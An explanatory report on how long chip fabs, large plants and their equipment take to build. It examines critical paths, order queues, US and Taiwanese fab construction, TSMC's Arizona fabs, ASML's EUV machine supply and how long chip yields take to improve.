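# How long fabs, power plants, transmission lines and large factories take to build, and which delays AI could remove

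## What is a lead time, and how do its parts add up?

Chip factories, power stations, transmission lines and very large industrial plants usually take from one year to more than ten years to go from a decision to useful operation. Much of that time is not spent on construction. The owner has to find a site, design the plant, get permits, raise money and order machinery from manufacturers that may have years of earlier orders to fill. After construction, engineers have to test the plant and bring it up to full output.

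Economists have long cared about these delays, because a firm that starts building a plant today has to guess what demand will be when the plant opens. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) took up the subject more recently, because AI companies now depend on new chip factories, data centres and power plants. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, expects lengthening lead times to slow the growth of these companies' computing capacity. More speculatively, if AI systems came to plan, engineer and manage industrial production, with people or robots doing the physical work, some of these delays would shrink and the rest would limit how fast such an economy could grow.

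The lead time of a project is the time from the decision to build or order something until it is in useful operation. Construction time is the part from the start of work on site to physical completion. During commissioning, engineers test and adjust the installed equipment until the plant is allowed to operate. The ramp is the time a finished plant takes to go from first output to full output. The ramp hardly matters for a warehouse, but a fab (a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers) can be complete and still be far from full production.

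### Where the clock starts and stops

Published lead times for the same kind of plant often differ because they cover different periods. Epoch AI counts a fab's lead time from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for the plant, a point it admits is vague, to somewhere between the first chips, when few may work, and production at full capacity. It estimates that a new cutting-edge fab takes 4 to 5 years, whereas construction of US fabs between 2010 and 2020 took around 2.5 years, mostly because the shorter figure leaves out permits and other work before construction.

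Nuclear power has official definitions of construction milestones, but they still leave room for confusion. In the *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports*, which covers the reactor database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), construction starts when builders pour the first major concrete for the base of the reactor building, so excavation isn't counted. The reactor later connects to the grid, runs in "trial operation", and enters commercial operation only when the contractors hand it over to the owner. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey of the industry, counts a reactor as started up when it connects to the grid, but notes that expected dates often refer to "commissioning", "completion" or "commercial operation" instead. Forecasts and outcomes are comparable only if they refer to the same event.

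Lead times measured from different starting points can show different trends for the same buildings. *Completion Time of Multifamily Projects Keeps Getting Longer* (2022), from the US home builders' association (NAHB), reported that new apartment buildings took 17.5 months on average from authorization to completion in 2021, and that this figure had been rising since 2013. The time from the start of construction to completion had stayed the same in recent years, so the increase was in the gap between authorization and the start of work. NAHB took this as evidence that getting authorization had become more burdensome. That doesn't quite follow, because neither measure includes the time spent obtaining authorization. A shortage of labour or money could explain the longer gap as well as paperwork could.

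### Which phases can overlap

A large project usually goes through site selection and design, permits, financing, equipment orders, site work, installation, commissioning and ramp-up, roughly in that order. Most owners start one phase before the previous one ends. They can apply for a permit with a partial design and finish the detailed drawings while the authority considers the application. Epoch AI points out that permitting can also start before the funding is in place. Owners can even order equipment with long delivery times before the final investment decision (the point at which they commit the money to build), though they risk losing a deposit if the project is cancelled.

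Later phases overlap less easily. Crews cannot install a machine until it has arrived and its foundation is built. Engineers can test some systems while electricians are still wiring others, but they cannot test the whole plant until all of it is in place. Dividing a project into separate buildings allows more overlap. Epoch AI expects this to shorten the lead times of very large data centres, because crews can work on several buildings at once and the first can open while the last is under construction. But it cautions that developers may want to learn from the early buildings before they commit to the later ones, which would put the steps back in sequence.

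Overlapping phases can also lead to rework. An owner who pours foundations before the design is settled may have to break them up. The IAEA's *Construction and commissioning of nuclear power plants* reports that the most successful projects have design, materials and personnel ready before construction starts, which amounts to advice against overlapping those phases.

Even within construction, spending runs well ahead of completion. For private US nonresidential projects worth $100 million or more that finished in 2024 and 2025, Census Bureau figures show 52% of the construction value in place twelve months after the month of start and 88% after twenty-four. The last eighth took another year or more. (These shares pool many projects, so part of the tail comes from a few slow ones.)

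### The critical path

When phases overlap, the lead time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, rather than the sum of all the phases' durations. *Best Practice 6*, in the scheduling guide of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, uses the interior of a house as an example. Flooring takes six working days, then kitchen cabinets take two and plumbing fixtures three, so the job takes at least eleven. The crew can fit the laundry-room cabinets, which take one day, while the kitchen cabinets go in, so that step could start a day late without delaying anything. Schedulers call this spare day float. Steps on the critical path normally have none, so a day's delay to any of them delays the whole project by a day.

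Suppose an industrial plant needs 12 months for permits and then 18 months for site work (all figures here are invented). The owner orders a large transformer on day one, and it takes 36 months to arrive. Commissioning takes 4 months and can't start until the site is ready and the transformer is there. The permits and site work are done after 30 months, but the transformer arrives after 36, so the whole project takes 40 months.

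| Change to the hypothetical plan | Permit and site work (months) | Transformer (months) | Whole project, with 4 months of commissioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 + 18 = 30 | 36 | 40 |
| Halve site work | 12 + 9 = 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Remove the permit | 18 | 36 | 40 |
| Transformer in 12 months | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| Transformer in 12 months, no permit | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| Same, and halve site work | 9 | 12 | 16 |

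Halving the time for site work saves nothing at first, because the project would still have to wait for the transformer. Cutting the transformer's lead time by 24 months saves only 6, because after the first 6 the permit and site work together take longer. Removing the permit saves nothing by itself, but it saves 12 months once the transformer arrives sooner. With both changes made, halving site work shortens the project from 22 months to 16. The time saved by speeding up one step depends on all the steps running in parallel with it, so construction time alone isn't enough to work out how much a faster way of building would save.

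GAO notes that a step isn't on the critical path just because it is important or takes a long time, though people tend to call such steps critical. A mundane step such as staff training can be on the path, and the path changes as some steps slip and others finish early.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose that the permit in the example takes 12 months half the time and 24 months the other half. Permit and site work now take 36 months on average, the same as the transformer, so a planner using averages would still expect the project to take 40. With a 12-month permit, the project still has to wait for the transformer and takes 40 months. With a 24-month permit, it takes 46, so the true average is 43. Schedules built from average durations come out too short partly because a delay in one step can push back the finish date, while completing a step early usually doesn't bring it forward. GAO's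 *Critical Path Management* warns that, with risks included, the path most likely to delay a project may differ from the one in the written schedule.

### Waiting in line

Most of the transformer's 36-month lead time could be queue time, the wait before work on the order begins, rather than time spent making it. The distinction matters because different remedies shorten queue time and manufacturing time.

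The basic tool is Little's law. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, state it as L = λW: in a steady queue, the average number of items in the system (L) equals the average rate at which items arrive (λ) multiplied by the average time each one spends there (W). In a steady queue orders leave as fast as they arrive, so the formula turns into a rule for buyers:

wait = orders waiting ÷ rate of delivery

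Their example is a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in process on average. Dividing 45,000 by 1,000 gives the average time a wafer spends in the factory, 45 days, without tracking individual wafers.

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, proves the law for a queue that is empty at the start and end of a period of length T, during which N items arrive. If A is the total waiting time of all the items, then the average number of items present is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average wait is A/N. The average number present therefore equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. The proof holds whatever order the queue moves in, so letting favoured customers jump ahead changes who waits but not the average wait, provided that the flow of orders stays the same.

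Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical transformer delivers 10 a month and has 360 orders on its books, with 300 waiting and 60 in production. By the law, an order spends 30 months in the queue and 6 in production, for a total of 36 months. If engineers cut production time to 3 months but the factory still finished only 10 transformers a month, the buyer would save 3 months. If the factory instead doubled its output to 20 a month, an order joining the same queue would wait 15 months instead of 30 and arrive after 21. The plant in the example would then open after 34 months rather than 40.

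Finishing each transformer faster can sometimes also increase the number a factory completes each month. If the factory's limit is its 60 production bays, halving the time each transformer occupies a bay doubles monthly output. If the limit is a scarce material, the freed bays would stand empty. So whether faster work shortens the queue depends on whether it eases the constraint that limits output.

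The steady-state condition matters when orders outpace deliveries. Little points out that his law, strictly speaking, describes what has happened and is not a forecast. If customers placed 15 orders a month with a factory that delivers 10, the backlog would grow by 60 orders a year, and a buyer would wait six months longer for delivery for each year they put off ordering. Delivery times on recently filled orders would then understate a new buyer's wait. This problem is familiar from the gas turbine backlog.

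### What economists have measured

Economists call the whole interval "time to build", and for a long time they had little data on it. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Facts About Time-To-Build*, Koeva Brooks (2000) collected newspaper and trade-journal reports on listed companies' plants. Construction lead times averaged around two years in most industries. They did not vary with the business cycle and generally did not depend on project size. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their plans.

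*K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025), another IMF working paper, covers a much larger sample of projects, all in India. It uses a commercial database of more than 100,000 investment projects, from steel plants to irrigation canals, and measures the time from announcement to completion for the roughly 43,000 that were completed. The median was 2.5 years and the mean about 3.5. One project in ten took 10 years or more, and one in twenty took over 15. Manufacturing was among the faster sectors and transport among the slower. The calculation excludes projects still unfinished when the data end in March 2022, and slow projects are more likely to be among them, so the true times are probably somewhat longer.

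The two papers disagree about the effect of size. In the Indian data, a project that costs 1% more takes 0.18% longer, or 0.15% longer when compared within its own industry. At the first rate, a project that costs ten times as much takes about one and a half times as long. A small sample of broadly similar plants could easily fail to show an effect that gradual, whereas the Indian projects range from a few hundred thousand dollars to well over $100 million. Recent American data also point to an effect of size. In the US Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*, manufacturing projects that finished in 2024 and 2025 took an average of 18.4 months if they cost between $10 million and $100 million, and 27.7 months if they cost more. The average over projects of every size was only 11.3 months, so it is a poor guide for planning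 a large plant.

Factory construction may have become a little slower. Manufacturing projects of $10 million or more averaged 18.7 months in the Census Bureau's table for 2017 and 2018, and 17.9 months in its table for 2021 and 2022. The latest table splits these projects into two groups by cost. Even the cheaper group averaged 18.4 months, so the overall average must have risen since the 2021 and 2022 table. A shift towards bigger projects could explain the increase.

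The American figures all leave out planning and permits, because owners report the work done each month from the start of construction to completion, as the Census Bureau's *Construction Length of Total Time Statistics Methodology* describes. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) found that planning a commercial building took about 17 months on average, and more than 28 when larger projects were given more weight. Planning time was counted from the hiring of an architect to the start of construction, on about 82,000 projects whose planning began between 1999 and 2010, according to HPAC Engineering's *Study*, a trade-magazine summary of the research. The samples and years differ from the Census Bureau's, but it seems fair to guess that planning a large building takes about as long as constructing it. Similarly, in India, about 40% of the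 recorded time across all the projects in the database, finished or not, passed between announcement and the start of implementation.

The choice of starting point also determines which projects the average includes. In *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024) found that developers abandoned roughly 40% of US commercial projects during planning. The revised version, *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, raises this to nearly half. Koeva Brooks's 9% is probably so low because companies tend to announce a plant only after dropping the doubtful ones.

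Fernandes and Rigato also tested whether time to build is a technical constant, as most economic models assume. After 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some commercial banks to set aside more money against bad loans, so firms that relied on those banks could borrow less. For each standard deviation of exposure to this squeeze, the chance that an unfinished project would be completed in a given period rose by 6%, while the number of new projects fell by 7.5%. If engineering alone set the pace, the squeeze should not have changed how quickly firms finished projects already under way. Fernandes and Rigato argue that firms short of credit want revenue soon, so they hurry the plants that are nearly done and put off the rest. Consistent with this, the acceleration was strongest in the projects closest to completion. Firms evidently had some room to build faster but had not used it, because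 speed costs money (schedulers call paying for it "crashing"). An average time to build is therefore a poor guide to the physical minimum, which is the time a step would need with a given method however much money or labour was available.

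## How long does it take to build a chip fab?

Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs around the world, estimates that a new one takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The machinery inside costs about the same in both places, so the American figure is probably well above the physical minimum. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from permits, working hours, labour or experience.

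### The order of the work

Few sites suit a modern fab. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the requirements. A fab can need hundreds of acres in an area with few earthquakes. The site should also be away from highways and railways, because the tools are sensitive to vibration. The largest fabs use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, and some estimates put a fab's water use at around five million gallons a day. If the site lacks power lines or water mains, someone has to build them too.

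Construction starts with earthworks and foundations. Crews then put up a frame much stiffer than an ordinary factory's, because the tools print features thousands of times thinner than a hair and a slight tremor can spoil them. Heavy concrete floors keep vibration from pumps and traffic away from the tools.

Inside the frame, crews build the cleanroom, a sealed hall with filtered air where the tools process the wafers. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as 70 feet tall with four levels, three of which only support the cleanroom. Fans push clean air through the room, while other equipment supplies ultra-pure water, gases and chemicals and treats the exhaust. The newsletter Construction Physics, cited by Quartz, estimates that these systems make up close to two-thirds of the cost of a fab building, compared with less than a fifth for a family house. A fab therefore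 needs many pipefitters and electricians, and much of their work can't start until the structure is up.

According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US*, once the building is finished, the chipmaker installs internal systems such as elevators and ventilation, checks that temperature, pressure and humidity hold steady, and only then moves the tools in. Moving them in earlier would be risky because building work creates dust.

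In a conference talk reported by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz described a large modern fab with a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres and 2,000 tools. Each tool needs about 50 connections to pipes, cables and ducts, or roughly 100,000 in all. The building takes 83,000 tons of steel, 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 30 to 40 million hours of work. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the work would take 7,500 to 10,000 people two years. Intel says a smaller fab with 1,200 tools takes three to five years and 6,000 construction workers to build.

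### Exyte's comparison

Exyte measures how long a fab takes to build from the start of permitting and design until the fab can begin processing wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the breakdown.

| Region | Permits and design (months) | Months before construction starts | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
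| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Because phases overlap, American crews start after 14 months even though permits and design may take up to 20.

An American fab takes 19 months longer in total than a Taiwanese one. Construction accounts for 11 of those months, and the steps before it account for the other 8. An American project that started construction as early as a Taiwanese one would still take 30 months. European projects start construction sooner than American ones but take just as long to build.

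Blaschitz gave experience as one of the main reasons. He said Taiwanese builders put up fabs all the time, so their drawings can leave out half the detail a Western contractor would need. Tom's Hardware also reports that Taiwan issues permits faster and that its construction sites run around the clock, unlike American and European ones.

Exyte has worked on close to 300 fabs in 30 years, so its estimates deserve some weight. But it also sells fab construction, so it has a financial interest in the diagnosis. Blaschitz's preferred remedy was "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the plant before anyone builds it, and specialist firms like Exyte would do that work. The figures are also round numbers from a talk, so an independent dataset is useful.

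### CSET's count of 635 fabs

VerWey used an industry database to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 fabs on new sites, built between 1990 and 2020. The worldwide average was 682 days, a little under two years. Japan was fastest with 584 days, followed by South Korea with 620, Taiwan with 654, Europe and the Middle East with 690, and China with 701. The Americas averaged 736 and Southeast Asia 781. (Press accounts tend to give the 736 days as the American figure, but it covers the whole region.)

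On these numbers, Taiwan builds fabs less than three months faster than the Americas, compared with 19 months in Exyte's comparison. VerWey leaves out permits and design before construction, which account for 8 months of Exyte's gap. Most of the remaining difference comes from averaging over three decades, because American fabs used to go up quickly. New US fabs took 665 days on average in the 1990s but 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan's took 610 days in the 1990s, 703 in the 2000s and 642 in the 2010s. In the 2010s alone, the United States was therefore about 9 months slower than Taiwan, close to Exyte's 11-month gap for construction.

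The two sources agree less on how long construction itself takes. VerWey's averages for the 2010s are about 30 months in the United States and 21 in Taiwan, while Exyte's figures are 24 and 13. VerWey's averages include projects that stalled, but Exyte's figures are a builder's typical schedules and probably don't. The sources may also define completion differently. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts a fab as "in production" from its first trial wafers, whereas chipmakers usually announce volume production, which comes later. The OECD also warns that the commercial fab databases rely partly on estimates and cover China poorly.

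Southeast Asia comes last in VerWey's ranking and second in Exyte's. Exyte's figure covers only Singapore and Malaysia, and VerWey's goes back to 1990, so both could be right. Singapore now offers chipmakers industrial estates with roads and power already in place, and some include ready-made buildings designed to limit vibration.

The evidence for the American slowdown comes from a small sample, since only 22 of the projects from the 2010s were in the United States. One fab that stood half-built for an extra five years would raise their average construction time by 83 days. About three such delays would account for the whole increase since the 1990s, so one delayed project can't explain it. Size doesn't seem to explain it either. China built 32 fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, in an average of 655 days each, while the United States built none that large on a new site.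 VerWey's data exclude expansions of existing fabs, a common way for leading chipmakers to add capacity.

### TSMC in Arizona and Kumamoto

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, announced a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2020 and began construction in April 2021 (Republic World, *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*). By late 2022, it was about to install the first tools (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Commits to $40 Billion Investment of Arizona Fab*). Volume production began in late 2024 (City of Phoenix, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*). The fab therefore took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, within Epoch AI's estimate of 4 to 5 years for a cutting-edge fab.

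Construction began less than a year in, and the first tools arrived about 20 months later. Installing equipment and reaching volume production took the remaining two years. The first tools can arrive while crews are still finishing other parts of a building, so construction may have caused some of the later delay too. TechPowerUp reports that bottlenecks held up the early work, and that TSMC has since dealt with many of them and identified reliable local contractors.

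TSMC first promised that its second Arizona fab would start production in 2026, but later pushed the target to 2028. In January 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reported that by October the target was the third quarter of 2027. If TSMC meets that target, the 2028 schedule had some slack. The Indian firms that Fernandes and Rigato studied could likewise speed up projects once they needed the revenue.

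By late 2026, TSMC had finished or was building four fabs in Arizona and was about to start a fifth phase. The dates for the third and fourth fabs come mainly from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). 周 reports in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that the third could start production as early as 2028, ahead of the previous target.

| TSMC Arizona | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
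|---|---|---|
| First fab | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Building complete since 2025, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Third fab | Under construction, first tools due September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | No firm date |
| Fifth phase | Groundbreaking due on 4 December 2026 | No firm date |

TSMC wants to build faster as it gains experience in Arizona. TechPowerUp reports that it aimed to build the third fab at roughly its Taiwanese pace, and New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* gives a target of two years. But Exyte says two years is normal for construction in the US, compared with 13 months in Taiwan.

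The dates so far don't show construction getting faster. Work on the third fab had begun by mid-January 2026 and its first tools are due in September 2027, so that stage will take at least 20 months, about as long as it took for the first fab. TSMC plans to save time after that stage. It expects the second fab to go from tool installation to volume production in about a year, half the time the first one needed. These are still plans, and a chipmaker may leave a building idle because its tools or customers aren't ready.

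TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, entered volume production in late 2024, about when its first Arizona fab did, but it is a less direct comparison because it makes specialty chips rather than cutting-edge ones. According to TrendForce, Wei said after construction of a second Kumamoto fab began that customer demand and market conditions would determine its production ramp-up. TSMC now plans to make more advanced chips there, with volume production in 2028, and UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that the work is on schedule. Because TSMC tied the timetable to demand, the 2028 date isn't good evidence of how fast anyone can build in Japan.

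### Why American fabs take longer

The owner's nationality doesn't seem to matter much. Blaschitz's example of fast construction was an American company's very large fab in Taiwan, which took about 20 months. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, took about three and a half years to get from the start of construction to volume production in Arizona. Site conditions probably matter more than the skill of the company commissioning the fab.

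VerWey attributes much of the delay to American permits. His data can't test this well, because he counts from the start of construction. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* explains that proposed plants have to go through extensive reviews before then. By Exyte's figures, a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan. Permits could account for at most 8 of those months, and some of those 8 are design time. State and local governments grant most of the environmental permits, so exempting fabs from federal environmental review leaves much of the process in place. Permits needn't take long at an established site, though. In January 2026, TSMC was applying for permission to build its fourth Arizona fab, and by July site preparation had begun.

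Round-the-clock work could plausibly save several months of construction, but the time saved wouldn't be proportional to the extra hours. A site that never closes has about four times the working hours of one that runs 40 hours a week, yet Taiwanese crews finish less than twice as fast as American ones. Night shifts don't reduce the amount of work, so fitting 30 to 40 million hours of labor into 13 months instead of 24 takes nearly twice as many people, about 14,000 to 18,000 on average. The main advantage of night shifts is that more people can work in the same space without getting in each other's way. An American owner could pay for round-the-clock work if enough qualified workers were available.

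Experience fits the historical record better than environmental review or night work does. The number of new US fab projects fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while average construction time rose by 38%. In China, the number rose from 75 in the 2000s to 95 in the 2010s, and the average time fell from 747 days to 675. The other two factors don't seem to have changed as US construction slowed. American environmental review dates from 1970, and there is no obvious reason to think that US builders worked through the night in the 1990s and then stopped.

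The correlation could also arise because chipmakers avoid countries where building is slow. Taiwan's record doesn't help much in settling this, because it built roughly the same number of fabs each decade while its construction times rose and then fell. Still, steady work seems to keep Taiwanese crews and suppliers in practice. TSMC had nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development in October 2026, and 13 of them were in Taiwan.

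A shortage of workers and a shortage of experience are hard to separate. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, from the early years of the US chip subsidies, found that few American builders had the expertise for these projects, and that fabs were competing with housing and other sectors for electricians and other trades. Suppliers also contributed to delays, often delivering mechanical and electrical equipment late even when the owner had ordered it well in advance and the manufacturer had confirmed the date. On one fab, a central system for tracking progress and risks cut the schedule by eight weeks.

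TSMC has since found many workers. Cirrone (2026), in *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*, puts the construction workforce in Phoenix at 12,000 to 15,000, and the federal government expects the expansion to employ another 40,000 people over four years. These figures suggest that a large, long programme can overcome a labour shortage, but they don't show how quickly new crews become as productive as those in Taiwan.

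Nearby suppliers probably save time too, although there is less evidence on how much. Fabs need a constant supply of specialty gases and chemicals, so the companies that make them tend to build next door. Taiwan already has these plants, but several of TSMC's suppliers had to plan new ones in Arizona. One Taiwanese gas company told VerWey's sources that building in the United States would cost five to six times as much.

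If local suppliers and trained contractors save a lot of time, a fab on a new site should take longer than the next one in Phoenix. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports a schedule consistent with that. In its application for tax relief on a possible Texas campus, TSMC puts the start of construction in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031. But TSMC hasn't committed to the site, and it has budgeted most of the tool spending for 2030, so it may not want the capacity any sooner.

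## What happens between a finished fab building and full output?

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about two years to go from its first tools to volume production. During this stage, engineers connect and adjust each tool and prove that the tools together can make working chips. They also have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

### From tool delivery to volume production

Crews first move a tool into the cleanroom, fix it in place and connect it to power, water, gases and exhaust, a job the industry calls hook-up. The manufacturer's engineers then calibrate it, for example by aligning its optics or checking that it heats a wafer evenly. After that, the chipmaker qualifies the tool by running test wafers until the results stay within narrow limits from day to day. Once at least one tool of every kind has qualified, the chipmaker can run wafers through the whole process for the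 first time to check that the equipment and the process steps work together. The OECD calls these wafers "first silicon".

| Step | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Tool delivery, counted from the order | 12–18 months, longer for some machines ordered in late 2026 |
| Hook-up | Weeks for a tool, many months for a fab |
| Calibration | Days to weeks for most tools, months for the most complex |
| Process qualification | Weeks to months |
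| First wafers through the whole process | About 3 months |
| Yield improvement | Often 1–2 years for a new process, less for a copied one |
| Start of volume production | 1–2 years after the first tools arrive |

Chipmakers rarely publish how long each step takes, so the figures for hook-up, calibration and qualification are rough guesses. The delivery time is Epoch AI's estimate for advanced chipmaking equipment. The range in the last row runs from the time TSMC plans for its second Arizona fab to the time its first one took.

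The steps overlap, so their durations add up to more than the total. Engineers can run wafers on the early tools while crews are still installing the later ones. The first complete pass needs only one tool of each kind, and the rest add capacity. A fab that installs 2,000 tools over 18 months must install about 26 a week, which means about 1,300 new connections a week at 50 per tool.

This also means that a fab's output is limited by whichever kind of tool has the least capacity. If it has enough etching machines for 40,000 wafers a month but enough lithography machines for only 20,000, its output is 20,000.

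### EUV machines

The scarcest tool for making advanced chips is often the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints their finest patterns. The *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report describes the Dutch company as the world's only manufacturer of these machines. In each machine, a laser hits droplets of tin, which give off ultraviolet light, and mirrors project that light onto the wafer in the pattern of the chip.

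ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, but some of the most important parts are each available from only one company. Carl Zeiss SMT makes the optics and Trumpf makes the laser. If Zeiss can't make mirrors faster, ASML has nowhere else to order them. ASML lists its dependence on such suppliers among its business risks.

Assembly accounts for less than half of the time a buyer waits. According to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, an EUV machine takes more than a year to arrive after the order, consistent with Epoch AI's 12 to 18 months. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters that building and testing one used to take about 22 weeks, or five months. The other 7 to 13 months must be queue time or time spent waiting for parts. ASML's backlog at the end of 2025 was €38.8 billion, about 14 months of sales at that year's rate. (This is a crude measure, because it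 covers all of the company's products and the sales figure includes servicing.)

The wait has since grown. By July 2026, ASML (2026) had received almost all the EUV orders it could fill in 2027, and many for 2028. A customer who ordered a machine in October 2026 would therefore probably wait until 2028, or roughly 15 to 26 months. In Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet said some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

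After delivery, setting up an EUV machine in the customer's fab probably takes another three or four months. ASML has offered some customers "fast shipments", in which it does part of the final testing at the customer's fab instead of at its own site. The machine arrives sooner, but engineers still have to finish the tests before the chipmaker can rely on it, so a fast shipment may speed up delivery more than it speeds up the first useful output.

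A new type of machine takes longer to bring into use. ASML's High-NA machines are EUV machines with larger optics that print finer patterns. ASML shipped the first High-NA model ready for volume manufacturing in April 2025, and in July 2026 it announced that Intel was using High-NA machines in production. Getting from shipment to production took about 15 months, even though customers had already practised on an earlier model. Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC around 2030.

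### How fast ASML can expand

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The 65 is an annual figure, though some online accounts give it as quarterly; ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026. The target is slightly higher than in April, when Dassen promised "at least 60", according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). ASML plans to expand capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% in 2028, which would bring it to about 85 machines a year and then 110.

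Much of the first increase could come from building each machine faster. Dassen wants to cut the 22 weeks to 15 or 16. By Little's law, building 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each means that ASML has about 27 in assembly at any time. At 15.5 weeks each, it could build about 92 a year in the same space, more than the 85 planned for 2027. This estimate overstates the remaining gain, because the 22-week figure is from a few quarters earlier and the 65 probably already includes some of the improvement. The estimate still suggests that assembly space needn't limit output in 2027, provided that suppliers can deliver enough parts.

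Two of the methods have possible drawbacks. ASML is shortening its test procedures, which Dassen says it can do without lowering quality. If he is wrong, some faults will turn up in customers' fabs, where they are more expensive. ASML is also converting clean-room space from research to production, and it warns in its annual report that putting production ahead of research in busy periods can hold back new products.

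ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The campus probably won't add much output before 2028, so the increase for 2027 has to come mostly from existing buildings. In October, Fouquet said the planned capacity would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and ASML was looking for ways to add more.

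Printing capacity should also grow faster than the number of machines. ASML's current model processes up to 230 wafers an hour, and a version due in 2027 will process 260. The 110 machines built in 2028 would be 1.7 times as many as the 65 built in 2026, but if all of them are the faster version, they would add about 1.9 times as much printing capacity. A fab gets the full benefit only if its other tools can process wafers as quickly.

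### Why yield takes so long to improve

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a material on the wafer, adds a light-sensitive coating, prints the pattern, develops it, etches away the excess and strips off the coating. It also bombards some layers with ions to change how the silicon conducts. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML. Three months is a reasonable rough estimate of the time an advanced wafer spends in the fab. A chip with 80 layers would take that long if each layer took a little over a day.

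A wafer spends much of that time waiting for a tool. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and processing times, the average time a wafer spends at a tool is:

time at the tool = processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the tool is busy)

A wafer spends twice its processing time at a tool that is busy half the time, and ten times its processing time at one that is busy 90% of the time. Owners want expensive tools to be busy, so wafers move slowly through a full fab. Early in the ramp, fewer wafers are in the queue and engineers can let urgent tests jump ahead, so a test may take well under three months. But a fab at this stage may have only one tool of a given kind, and a breakdown would hold up every wafer that still needs it.

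Better lithography can also remove steps. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how much light the optics gather. High-NA machines raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest feature 40% smaller. Chipmakers can then sometimes replace two or three exposures with one and skip the extra coating and etching.

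The time a wafer takes matters most during the ramp, because engineers often can't tell whether a change has worked until the wafer is complete. They make a change, run wafers, measure the chips and then decide what to try next. Suppose the ramp lasts 18 months:

| Kind of test | Time per cycle | Sequential cycles in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full process in 3 months, next test starts at once | 3 months | 6 |
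| Same, plus a month to analyse results and prepare the next test | 4 months | 4 |
| Full process in 6 months, next test starts at once | 6 months | 3 |
| Two-week partial process, plus a week of analysis | 3 weeks | 26 |

Instant analysis would therefore raise the number of full cycles from four to six. Getting beyond six would require wafers to move through the fab faster.

Those two extra cycles can matter a lot. In a simple standard model, yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose a new process starts with 0.5 defects per square centimetre and each cycle removes 30% of the remaining defects (both numbers are invented). For a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres, yield would start below 2%, then reach 38% after four cycles and 62% after six. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, the same improvements would raise yield from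 61% to 89% and then 94%. In practice, chipmakers can switch off the faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, so the difference is usually smaller.

Engineers can test several changes at once by dividing a batch of wafers into groups and giving each group a different setting. They can also start a new batch every week without waiting for the last one to finish. In an 18-month ramp with a three-month process, that would give them results from about 65 batches. But each result would reflect a decision made three months earlier, and if each experiment depended on the result of the one before, engineers could complete at most six.

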